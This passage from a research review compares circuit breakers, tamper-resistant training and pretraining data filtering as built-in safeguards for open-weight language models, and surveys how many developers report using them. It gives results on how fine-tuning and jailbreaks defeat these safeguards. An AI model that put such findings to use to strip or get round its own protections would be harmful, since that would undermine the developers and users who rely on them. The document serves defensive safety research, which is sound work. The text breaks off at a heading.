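Circuit breakers, tamper-resistant training and pretraining data filtering build protection into a model's weights, so every copy starts out with it, whereas a safety classifier protects a model only while someone runs the classifier. Developers apply the three methods at different stages and against different threats. Comparisons of adoption speed should account for how well each method worked when its paper came out, because it is unfair to call a developer slow for passing over a method that wasn't ready.

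### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are meant to work even when a prompt gets past a model's refusal training, so Zou and colleagues aimed their training at the representations (the numbers that pass between layers) behind harmful answers.

Their method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the team generated with a model that had no safety training. They removed examples that closely resembled the prompts in HarmBench, which they planned to use as a test. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refused fairly well, so they added examples of refusals to its retain set to keep the new training from weakening its refusals.

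Each set has its own loss. Write h for the original model's representation of a piece of text at some layer, and h′ for the representation in the model being trained. For harmful text, the loss is

max(0, h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between h and h′. Suppose h is (3, 4). Training starts with h′ equal to h, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training turns h′ to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, and so is the loss. Turning h′ further, to (−3, −4), would lower the cosine to −1 but leave the loss at 0, so the loss doesn't push h′ past a right angle. At that angle, h′ has no component left in the original direction, and the later layers would need that component to continue the harmful answer.

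The loss on the retain set is the distance ‖h − h′‖, which is zero only if the representation hasn't changed. At step t of T, the harmful-text loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. Training therefore starts with all the weight on disrupting the representations of harmful text and ends with equal weight on both losses.

Zou and colleagues applied circuit breakers at two layers of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

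| Measure | Mistral, before and after | Llama 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with plain harmful requests | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| Average compliance over ten test conditions | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Average on knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 → 65.4 | 68.8 → 68.3 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

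Average compliance with harmful requests fell by 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama 3, while general ability fell by less than 1%. After 20 minutes of training, the Mistral model complied with fewer plain harmful requests than Llama 3 had with Meta's refusal training alone. For comparison, the team tested a Mistral model from the HarmBench project that had been trained against one way of defeating refusals. It complied 31.7% of the time on average and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench.

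The main drawback was more refusals of harmless requests. Zou and colleagues tested 500 real requests to a chatbot and found that Llama 3's refusal rate nearly tripled, to 6.2%. A developer might well have accepted that rate, since Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

The method also has a narrower purpose than these averages might suggest, because it targets content that a model should never produce. The team focused on single exchanges rather than long conversations. The method worked best on harms similar to those in the training set, and training on cybercrime alone carried over to other harms less well than training on broader categories did. It would be hard to apply to the exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 completed for CAISI, because defenders sometimes need the same answers as attackers.

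Zou and colleagues also tested a small probe that monitors the model's representations without changing them and stops the answer if they look harmful. With the better of two probes, average compliance over five conditions was 14.3% for Mistral and 6.8% for Llama 3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for circuit breakers. A company running its own service might prefer the probe because the company can then show users a proper message instead of broken text. In an open-weight release, though, users can leave out the probe, just as they can leave out a safety classifier.

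A month after the circuit breakers paper appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that the method was less robust than its developers had claimed, although the finding may not carry over fully to realistic conditions.

Circuit breakers do badly against fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models on harmful data and measured how often they complied with HarmBench requests. Llama 3 with circuit breakers complied 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only Meta's refusal training. Six of the people who developed circuit breakers also worked on that paper, so the result didn't come from a rival group.

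### Tamper-resistant training

TAR, the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed, trains a model to keep its safeguard after tampering. For hazardous knowledge, it works like this:

1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard, which turns the model's representations of hazardous text into noise.
2. The software simulates tampering by briefly fine-tuning the model on hazardous text.
3. At several points in this simulated run, it measures how much of the knowledge has come back.
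4. It works out which changes to the tampered weights would reverse the recovery, and applies those changes to the weights from before the tampering.
5. In the same update, it trains the model on ordinary text and keeps its representations of that text close to what they were after the first step.
6. It discards the tampered weights and starts again from the second step.

The fourth step is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every original weight through the whole simulated run, which is impractical with billions of weights.

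Write θ for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after simulated tampering. Training minimises

λ_TR · L_TR(θ′) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where L_TR is low if the safeguard has survived, L_retain is low if the model still works normally, and the two λs set the balance between them.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. The team got better results by maximising the tampered model's entropy than by maximising its prediction error. When they maximised the error, it rose sharply for the first few steps of tampering and then came back down, so the safeguard only delayed the recovery. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions. With four possible next words, it is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. High entropy after tampering means that the model is still guessing. To protect refusals instead of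 restricting knowledge, the team used the DPO loss, with a refusal as the preferred answer.

TAR's developers tested it on Llama 3 8B with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything directly hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%, so a good safeguard keeps the model's score close to that.

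| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after tampering | Best earlier method, after tampering | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The scores after tampering are averages over 24 to 26 different fine-tuning runs. Most of these were far longer than the 64-step runs in TAR's own training, so the protection carried over to conditions the model hadn't been trained against. The earlier methods had also pushed scores down at first, but fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back.

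This protection lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points on average, a large drop given that developers compete over much smaller differences. A lower λ_TR reduces the loss. With it set to 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity version scored 62.5% on general knowledge and 39.9% on hazardous biology after tampering. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 therefore lowers general knowledge by nearly eight points and improves tamper resistance by less than five.

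TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, not far below the 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's MT-Bench score, measured before tampering, from 8.1 to 6.3. If the scores are comparable, that is a full point below Zephyr-7B, a smaller model from 2023.

Legitimate users could still fine-tune a model protected with TAR. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity version's economics score by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the model may perform poorly if a user's data includes material on the restricted subject. A vaccine laboratory could run into this problem if it fine-tuned the biosecurity version on its own papers.

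Tamirisa and colleagues also had to correct some of their first results. The ordinary text in the retain data contained a good deal of hazardous material, which left a weakness that disappeared when the team cleaned the data and retrained the model. Outside researchers then found that resistance over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on the order of the examples. The team traced this to a default setting in a software library, which had made their test runs too similar to their training runs. In the corrected tests, protection generally held for 500 steps and became unpredictable by 1,000.

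TAR also takes more compute than circuit breakers. For hazardous knowledge, it used 750 updates, each with a 64-step simulated fine-tuning run, for a total of 48,000 simulated steps. The team used eight A100 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model and listed larger models as a problem for future work.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models under a wide range of conditions and found that current tamper-resistance defences mostly fail. TAR helped slightly but greatly reduced the models' general ability.

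### Filtering hazardous text before pretraining

Fine-tuning can often bring back suppressed knowledge quickly because much of it is still in the weights. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter.

The first stage is a keyword search. A language model generated the blocklist from 24,453 scientific documents collected for WMDP. Almost 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few blocked terms to need further checks. The search runs without GPUs, so covering hundreds of millions of documents is inexpensive.

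The second stage is a small classifier that scores each document the keyword search flagged. The software removes documents that score above a threshold. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text. Together, the two stages took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

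The team combined the filtering stages in two ways. The stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which removed 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weaker filter treated the pretraining text the same way, but during annealing it kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless, so it removed 4.96% there. An ordinary medical article can contain two blocked terms, and the team chose to lose such articles rather than miss hazardous ones.

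They then pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same architecture, one of them on unfiltered text. Such a clean comparison is rare because few groups can afford to pretrain the same model several times to test one change in the data.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the test, because a model could score 46% on the biology part of WMDP just by choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

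On the 868 multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breakers lowered the score further. On the version that did not show the answer options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The team found no noticeable loss of ability outside biology.

Filtering withstood fine-tuning much better than circuit breakers did. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The team estimated that this was more than ten times what the post-training methods could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the hazardous knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breakers. This matters in practice because most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its safeguards.

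These results need some caution because they come from the team's own tests. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the best methods at several hundred. TamperBench tested refusal-based defences but not filtered models, so it neither supports nor undermines these results. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms, since somebody who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect finding suitable expert text to be harder, given that the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, but they didn't test this.

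The models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the models reached 50% on the standard biology test and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering experiments. None of the models had chat training, and all the tests consisted of multiple-choice questions about related knowledge rather than real hazardous tasks.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given to it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore find and use some of what the filter had removed. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could read the text directly, so the model would add less than if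 it had already known the material.

Circuit breakers helped here because they impaired the model's answers even when the abstract contained the solution. Models with both filtering and circuit breakers performed best overall but still failed the team's hardest test.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding deliberately false biology documents to the annealing stage, because a model that had learned wrong facts should, in theory, be harder to retrain than one that had learned none. The false documents brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The team suspects that they made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

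Filtering also seems to suit some kinds of harm better than others. Other researchers found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can find the small number of documents that contain precise scientific facts, but that a model can learn to insult people or go along with harmful requests from many sources, because neither depends on precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer that filters its data will still need refusal training.

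### Why filtering may have worked less well in gpt-oss

The best-known evidence against data filtering concerns gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and other researchers found an implementation of filtering ineffective on these models, and suggest that filtering can work but may depend on how developers implement it.

Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, so it is hard to be more specific. If OpenAI filtered a narrow set of topics while O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything that mentioned two suspicious terms, that alone could make their results differ. Casper and colleagues write that filtering appears to work for whole areas of science but not for more niche topics.

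Model size may also matter. The larger gpt-oss model has roughly 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. The amount of training text could matter too. A filter that catches 99% of hazardous documents misses 100 if the original data contains 10,000 of them, and 2,000 if it contains 200,000. A model may need only a few good explanations of a subject to learn it.

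O'Brien and colleagues could compare their filtered model with an unfiltered one that was otherwise almost identical. Outsiders have no unfiltered gpt-oss, so it is difficult for them to separate the effect of the filter from everything else that OpenAI did.

The gpt-oss result makes it risky to assume that a large commercial model would get the same protection as the small models, though it doesn't contradict the finding for those models. The more optimistic view of filtering also comes partly from the method's developers, since Casper and O'Brien are the first two authors on both papers.

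### When each method was ready to use

In June 2024, circuit breakers were ready for a developer to try as an extra defence against harmful prompts, though they were never ready as a defence against fine-tuning. The code was public, training took minutes, and the developer could add them at the end of post-training without changing any earlier step. Schwinn's findings weaken the case for trying them but don't refute it, because ordinary refusal training isn't robust either, and developers use it because it is better than nothing. Circuit breakers only had to improve on refusal training without excessive drawbacks, and in the published tests they did. The main gap in the evidence was that the language models in those tests had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

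TAR wasn't ready in August 2024, and the TamperBench results suggest that it still wasn't two years later. Tamirisa and colleagues presented it mainly as evidence that progress was possible, which is fair. O'Brien and colleagues considered using it as a baseline in their experiments but left it out because it needed a lot of computation and was delicate. A commercial developer would have had the same problems, and customers would have noticed the drop in the model's general ability.

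Developers already commonly filtered training data by blocking websites known for adult or toxic content. A tested method for keeping hazardous biology knowledge out of a model was published in August 2025, with a known overhead and evidence that the filtering's effect survives fine-tuning. A model released that autumn had probably finished pretraining before the method was published, so its developer could have added circuit breakers in an afternoon but would have had to restart pretraining to filter the data.

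## What reviews of developers' documents show about the use of these defences

Configuration files don't show whether a developer used circuit breakers, tamper-resistant training or data filtering, so most of the evidence comes from developers' own documents. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents of ten popular language model families, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute covered nine leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither group found a leading open-weight release with tamper-resistant training, but Casper's team recorded that developers hadn't mentioned it, while the institute mostly recorded that they didn't have it.

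### Choosing and grading ten model families

Using Hugging Face's download counts from 15 October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most all-time downloads among those that had released a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) that year. They then picked each organisation's most downloaded foundation model. When several sizes of a model shared a report, as with Qwen3, they treated the family as one entry.

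Counting one family per organisation stops Alibaba's many models from dominating the list. It also gives a university group's experimental model, LLaDA-8B, the same weight as Google's Gemma 3. The list has no model from Meta or Mistral, so it doesn't cover all the best-known developers.

The team read each family's technical report or model card for five kinds of safeguard:

- data curation for safety
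- tamper-resistant training
- tampering tests, which measure how harmful a model becomes after someone alters it
- staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually
- provenance methods, which help people trace where a model came from and how others have changed it

They graded each mention by length: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

This scale measures how much a developer wrote, which may have little to do with how much it did. A developer that removed all hazardous biology from its pretraining data and said so in two sentences would get a lower grade than one that wrote a whole section about removing swear words. The team acknowledges this and says that the table isn't a scorecard. The team doesn't report how often two readers agreed on a grade, though they would have had little to disagree about when a document didn't mention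 a defence.

### What the ten developers reported

| Model family | Developer | Data curation for safety | Tamper-resistant training | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | No mention | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention | No mention |
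| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned staged release or provenance methods either, so developers had written something in only seven of the 50 possible places.

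Six of the ten developers reported some data curation for safety, but fewer than six reported filtering their pretraining data, because some of the paragraph-length accounts, as Casper and colleagues note, are about safety fine-tuning in midtraining or post-training. The review counts any safety-related curation, whether it removed abusive text or instructions for growing a virus. The review covers models released in 2025, but IBM's dedicated section is in a 2024 document, so that section presumably describes an earlier version of Granite.

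The count of zero for tamper-resistant training doesn't depend on such judgements. It probably covers circuit breakers too, because the review discusses them alongside TAR as an existing method for making models resist tampering. However, the review excludes ordinary safety fine-tuning, so the reviewers might not have counted a developer that described circuit breakers only as a defence against jailbreaks.

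The review deliberately excluded general refusal training, so DeepSeek-R1 has "no mention" in every column even though DeepSeek described safety training in its R1 paper. The review also excluded the safety classifiers that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia released alongside their models. Someone who read the table as a summary of all safety work would badly underestimate what these companies did.

OpenAI's entry for tampering tests is an exception, though such tests don't protect a model from tampering. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to see how dangerous it could become, and published the results in a separate paper. Casper's team knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this.

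### Image and video models

The review also covers image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Its text gives their number as five, but its table lists six: Stable Diffusion 1.x, Stable Video Diffusion, FLUX, Wan2.x, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Only the reports on FLUX and Wan2.x mention data curation for safety, in one to three sentences each. None of the reports on the six models mentions any of the other safeguards.

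These models add little to the evidence on adoption speed. The paper on Stable Diffusion dates from 2021, about three years before circuit breakers and TAR, so it couldn't have mentioned them. The low count for data curation is also hard to interpret, because the review included these models for their known misuse. If a developer had removed sexual images from its training data, its model would probably have been less useful for deepfakes and so less likely to be on the list.

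### Three readings of the silence

Casper and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap between the known risks and the reported safeguards: developers aren't widely using these techniques, they use them without documenting them, or effective methods don't yet exist. The third would be a reason for the first, so a measure of adoption only needs to distinguish techniques that developers didn't use from techniques they used but didn't report.

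The likelihood of unreported use depends on the technique. A developer that had used TAR, which requires extra computation and reduces general knowledge, would have had good reason to say so, if only to explain the lower scores. Data filtering is easier to leave out of a report because its basic forms are so common that a developer may no longer think them worth mentioning, just as DeepSeek apparently saw no need to cite a source for RMSNorm.

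If a developer's documents don't mention a defence, that is fairly good evidence that the developer doesn't use tamper-resistant training, but poor evidence that it doesn't filter its data. An example with invented numbers shows why. If 100 of 1,000 developers use tamper-resistant training and 80 of them mention it, then 20 of the 920 that don't mention it use it, or about 2%. If only 20 of the 100 mention it, that share rises to about 8%. But if 500 of the 1,000 filter their data and half of those mention it, a third of the developers that don't mention filtering still do it.

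### An indicator that states absence

The *AI Safety Index* has 37 indicators, including "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning". This indicator distinguishes fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where the company's safety filters stay active, from fine-tuning downloaded weights, where users may be able to disable every protection unless the model has tamper-resistant controls. The Future of Life Institute published a version of the indicator in July 2025 and updated it that November and again in July 2026.

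| Edition | Companies covered | Companies listed as releasing weights | Entries stating "No tamper-resistant safeguards" |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| November 2025 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The first two editions give the same verdict on every company that had released weights. The November entries cover gpt-oss, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 1, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3. Grok 1's entry is not evidence about adoption, because xAI released the model in March 2024, before the papers on circuit breakers and TAR came out.

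In the 2026 edition, the phrase is missing from the entries for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. The Future of Life Institute gives no reason and describes no new tamper-resistant safeguard for either. OpenAI can't have added one to the copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded, so the Institute most likely just changed its wording. But a researcher who built a dataset by searching for the phrase would conclude that both companies had adopted tamper resistance within eight months.

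The links in the 2026 entries also give weak support for the claims. The entry for DeepSeek V4 links to the page for R1, a much older model, the entry for GLM-5 links to GLM-4.6, and the entry for Mistral Large 3 links to a page of Google search results. The institute's staff may well have read the right documents and failed to update the links, but readers can't use these links to check the verdicts.

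A developer could have used circuit breakers in every model it released and still have received the entry "No tamper-resistant safeguards", because circuit breakers don't survive fine-tuning.

### The same silence in two reviews

DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss appear in both Casper's table and the institute's November sheet. For tamper-resistant training, the table has "No mention" for all four and the sheet has "No tamper-resistant safeguards". Both reviews relied mainly on public documents, so these entries probably record the same finding in different words.

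If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or releasing weights, the Future of Life Institute's index treats both as unavailable to the public, under a written rule. This is sensible, because nobody can offer a public download in secret. The index has no similar rule for safeguards, which a developer could quite easily build into a model without telling anyone.

The institute also says that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in their disclosures, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't respond. All four are among the six companies that the 2026 edition lists as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

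The institute's verdicts are still probably correct. Casper's team reports that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning are usually enough to undo the effects of even the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods. The institute could have made its case much stronger by fine-tuning each model on harmful examples and reporting how quickly the refusals disappeared. If they disappeared quickly, that would show that the released model had no working tamper resistance, though it wouldn't prove that the developer had never tried tamper-resistant training.

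The two reviews cover many of the same models, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The institute's review mainly adds Meta and Mistral, which are missing from Casper's list, and extends the record to June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### Reports on DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5

The technical reports on two leading releases of 2026 cover capability techniques at length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has a section on the Muon optimiser and another on implementing it efficiently. Its table of contents lists sections on attention, low-precision training and Chinese writing, but none on safety. By the standard of Casper's review, the report therefore has no dedicated safety section, though it may still include a sentence or a paragraph on safety under data construction or post-training.

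DeepSeek's summary of its post-training also does not clearly mention safety. The company trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them. DeepSeek lists these fields only as examples, so it may also have trained a specialist in refusing harmful requests.

In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai explains in more detail how it chose the model's pretraining data. It used one classifier to find high-quality web pages and another to find pages with useful world knowledge among otherwise mediocre text. For code, it trained classifiers to recognise less common programming languages. Casper's team deliberately left quality filters like these out of its count. Z.ai also collected more scientific text from web pages, books and papers to improve the model's reasoning. A filter for hazardous biology would have removed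 some text of this kind.

The GLM-5 report gives test results for attention designs that Z.ai didn't adopt. Because Z.ai was willing to describe work that never reached the final model, it is a little less likely to have used an unusual safety technique without mentioning it.

Evidence on many other leading models is still limited. Neither review covers Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Glimmer. The 2026 index lists Gemma 4 but doesn't record whether it has tamper-resistant safeguards.

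### Research models and the inventors' own product

The clearest exceptions are research models. The set that O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025 includes models pretrained on filtered data, models with circuit breakers and models with both. Some also underwent latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a model's internal activations to provoke unwanted behaviour and train the model to resist it. EleutherAI hosts the weights on Hugging Face.

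O'Brien's team had no part in inventing circuit breakers, so this counts as outside adoption. It came about 14 months after the circuit breakers paper appeared, close to the 12 to 15 months that refusal training took to reach StableVicuna and Llama 2-Chat. But Llama 2-Chat was a flagship product, while O'Brien's team did not intend these models to compete with leading ones of the same size.

Zou and colleagues also described Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls. Gray Swan AI, a company that some of the inventors founded, offered it as a product, apparently without releasing the weights. Cygnet shows that the inventors thought circuit breakers were good enough to sell, but not that other developers had adopted the method or that it had entered open-weight models.

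### gpt-oss and a negative lag

OpenAI is the most prominent developer in Casper's table that filtered data for an open-weight model. It released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, a few days before the *Deep Ignorance* preprint. The adoption lag for data filtering is therefore slightly negative when measured from that preprint.

OpenAI can't have learned the method from the preprint, because it must have filtered the pretraining data months before the preprint appeared. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, a closed model released in May 2024, so it was using some form of hazardous-data filtering at least 15 months before the preprint. Falcon-40B's three-day lag for grouped-query attention was misleading for the same reason.

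An earlier starting date gives a very different result. The work on filtering harmful training data that Casper and colleagues cite includes a 2022 paper. Counting from then, the idea took about three years to reach gpt-oss, which is the kind of delay the hypothesis predicts for safety techniques.

2022 is the better date for the general idea of removing harmful text, and 2025 for the specific two-stage biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Neither review can show whether anyone has used that filtering method since. Casper's list stops in October 2025, too soon after the preprint for most developers to have used the method, and the institute's indicator doesn't cover training data.

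### What zero out of ten can support

If the ten families in Casper's table were a random sample of open-weight releases, and a share p of all releases used tamper-resistant training, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

(1 − p)¹⁰.

If 10% of releases use a technique, there is a 35% chance that a sample of ten will include none of them. That chance falls to 5% if about 26% of releases use it. Finding no cases in ten releases would therefore rule out a true rate above about 26%, with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 15% or 20%. A researcher would need 59 releases with no cases to lower that limit to 5%.

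The other counts would be just as imprecise. Six out of ten for data curation would be consistent with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and one out of ten for tampering tests would be consistent with a true rate from under 1% to 45%.

These calculations don't really apply, because the ten families weren't a random sample. None of their documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, and as a claim about these ten alone, that finding has no sampling error. As an estimate for open-weight releases in general, it could be biased in either direction. Popular models come mostly from large companies that can afford expensive defences, which would make the rate in the table too high. But a model weakened by TAR would probably get fewer downloads, so choosing models by popularity could also exclude releases that used it.

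The models' release dates limit the conclusion further. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only five months after the TAR preprint, so the lack of any mention of TAR in its documents shows very little about whether adoption takes years. The newest models in the table came out in about August 2025. Assuming that these ten developers would have reported using either method, the table therefore shows no adoption for up to about 14 months after circuit breakers were published and up to about 12 months after TAR. Accepting the institute's verdicts as well extends the period for TAR to about 22 months but doesn't change the one for circuit breakers.

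## How a fair comparison could be made

If a comparison sets RoPE, GQA and FlashAttention against circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training, the choice of techniques largely determines the result. The first three are famous because developers adopted them, while the other two come up in debates about open-weight models partly because developers didn't. This mistake is usually called survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that succeeded.

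The bias is only partial, since refusal training and safety classifiers did spread, and latent attention is still used in well under half of new releases. But nobody has chosen the lists of capability and safety techniques by the same rule, so if safety techniques appear to spread slowly, that could be because most published techniques do.

### What happens to most capability techniques

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why so few of the many proposed changes to the transformer had caught on. They rebuilt about 50 variants in one codebase and trained each at roughly 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and tried to hold either the parameter count or the amount of computation constant. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and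 English-to-German translation.

Most of the changes didn't help, but SwiGLU raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 71.7 to 76.0. RMSNorm raised it to 75.5 and made training about 5% faster. The other changes that helped were mostly simple, made the model bigger or slower, or had first been developed in the same codebase. That last group suggests that a technique's benefit can depend on details of the software around it.

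A technique could do badly in the comparison because the team rebuilt it incorrectly or used the wrong settings. The team asked the creators of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who answered said it was correct. It also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary transformer. SwiGLU's inventor was on the team, which is still a reason for caution.

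Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model that already had RoPE, GQA and SwiGLU. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline. With 19 tests at the usual 5% standard, there is about a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant, so they applied a stricter standard. Two changes passed, but one of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Five changes made the smaller model clearly worse.

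The paper's title is slightly more negative than its data. The team also trained seven promising changes successfully at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But it trained that larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven changes look good. The team chose its modifications to cover different parts of the network, not at random. Each already had a published test on a model with at least half a billion parameters, so the selection probably excluded the weakest ideas.

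Both studies measured whether techniques help, not whether developers use them. Lu and colleagues' survey of small models comes closer to measuring adoption. They found only a few new architectural features, such as OpenELM using different settings in each layer and MobiLlama reusing one set of feed-forward weights throughout the network. They saw no strong evidence that these features beat the ordinary transformer, and other research groups and companies hadn't generally adopted them. The exception was an older technique that uses the same weights to read words in and to predict words.

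Most capability techniques therefore go unadopted too. The list that Narang and colleagues tested is the closest to a fair sample, because they fixed it in February 2021, two years before LLaMA. Zhao and colleagues describe the standard design of later open-weight models as RoPE, GQA, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and only SwiGLU and RMSNorm were on the 2021 list. Mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token uses only part of the network, were also on it and have spread widely. Most of the rest, such as Fixup and the Funnel Transformer, are hard to find in any well-known open-weight language model. No matching list of safety techniques exists from 2021, so nobody can say whether safety techniques were adopted less often.

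### Drawing both lists before the outcome is known

A sounder study would go as follows:

1. Choose a source of papers and a period, such as preprints about language models from 2023 and 2024. Draw a random sample of capability techniques and a random sample of safety techniques from it, without looking up what happened to them.
2. Fix a list of open-weight releases and their dates.
3. Write down what would count as adopting each technique, then have two people check every release independently.
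4. Record techniques that nobody has adopted as censored on the last day of observation, instead of leaving them out.
5. For each group, plot the share of techniques still unadopted against the time since publication, and compare the two curves.

Both the source of papers and the rule for including them could skew the comparison. A sample of conference papers would miss RoPE, which went from a preprint to a journal, and Muon, which first appeared as code and a blog post. Preprints are a better source, though they would also miss Muon. If the study required a test on a model with at least half a billion parameters, as Zhao and colleagues did, it would include circuit breakers and TAR but exclude RoPE and FlashAttention, which were first tested on smaller models. A rule that required only public code, or enough detail to write it, would treat capability and safety techniques more evenly.

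Researchers also need a rule for methods such as RLHF that serve both capability and safety. The simplest is to mark them as mixed and run the analysis three times, counting them first as capability techniques, then as safety techniques, and then leaving them out. The researchers should record the stage of training at which each technique is used. They could then compare a post-training defence with DPO, another post-training method, rather than with RoPE, which a developer has to choose before pretraining.

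The list of releases could include one flagship model per organisation every six months. A technique would count as adopted if one of these models used a recognisable version of it, and adoption by the inventors' own organisation would go in a separate column.

Two coders are necessary because the documents are often vague, and simple agreement between them can mislead when adoption is rare. Suppose they check 100 pairs of techniques and releases. Both say "adopted" for 2 pairs and "not adopted" for 90, and each says "adopted" for 4 pairs where the other disagrees. They agree 92% of the time. But each says "adopted" only 6% of the time, so coders who guessed at those rates would agree on 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%, of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

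κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders agreed about the easy cases but hardly at all about which developers adopted anything. They would need clearer rules before their data was worth analysing.

### An example with five techniques

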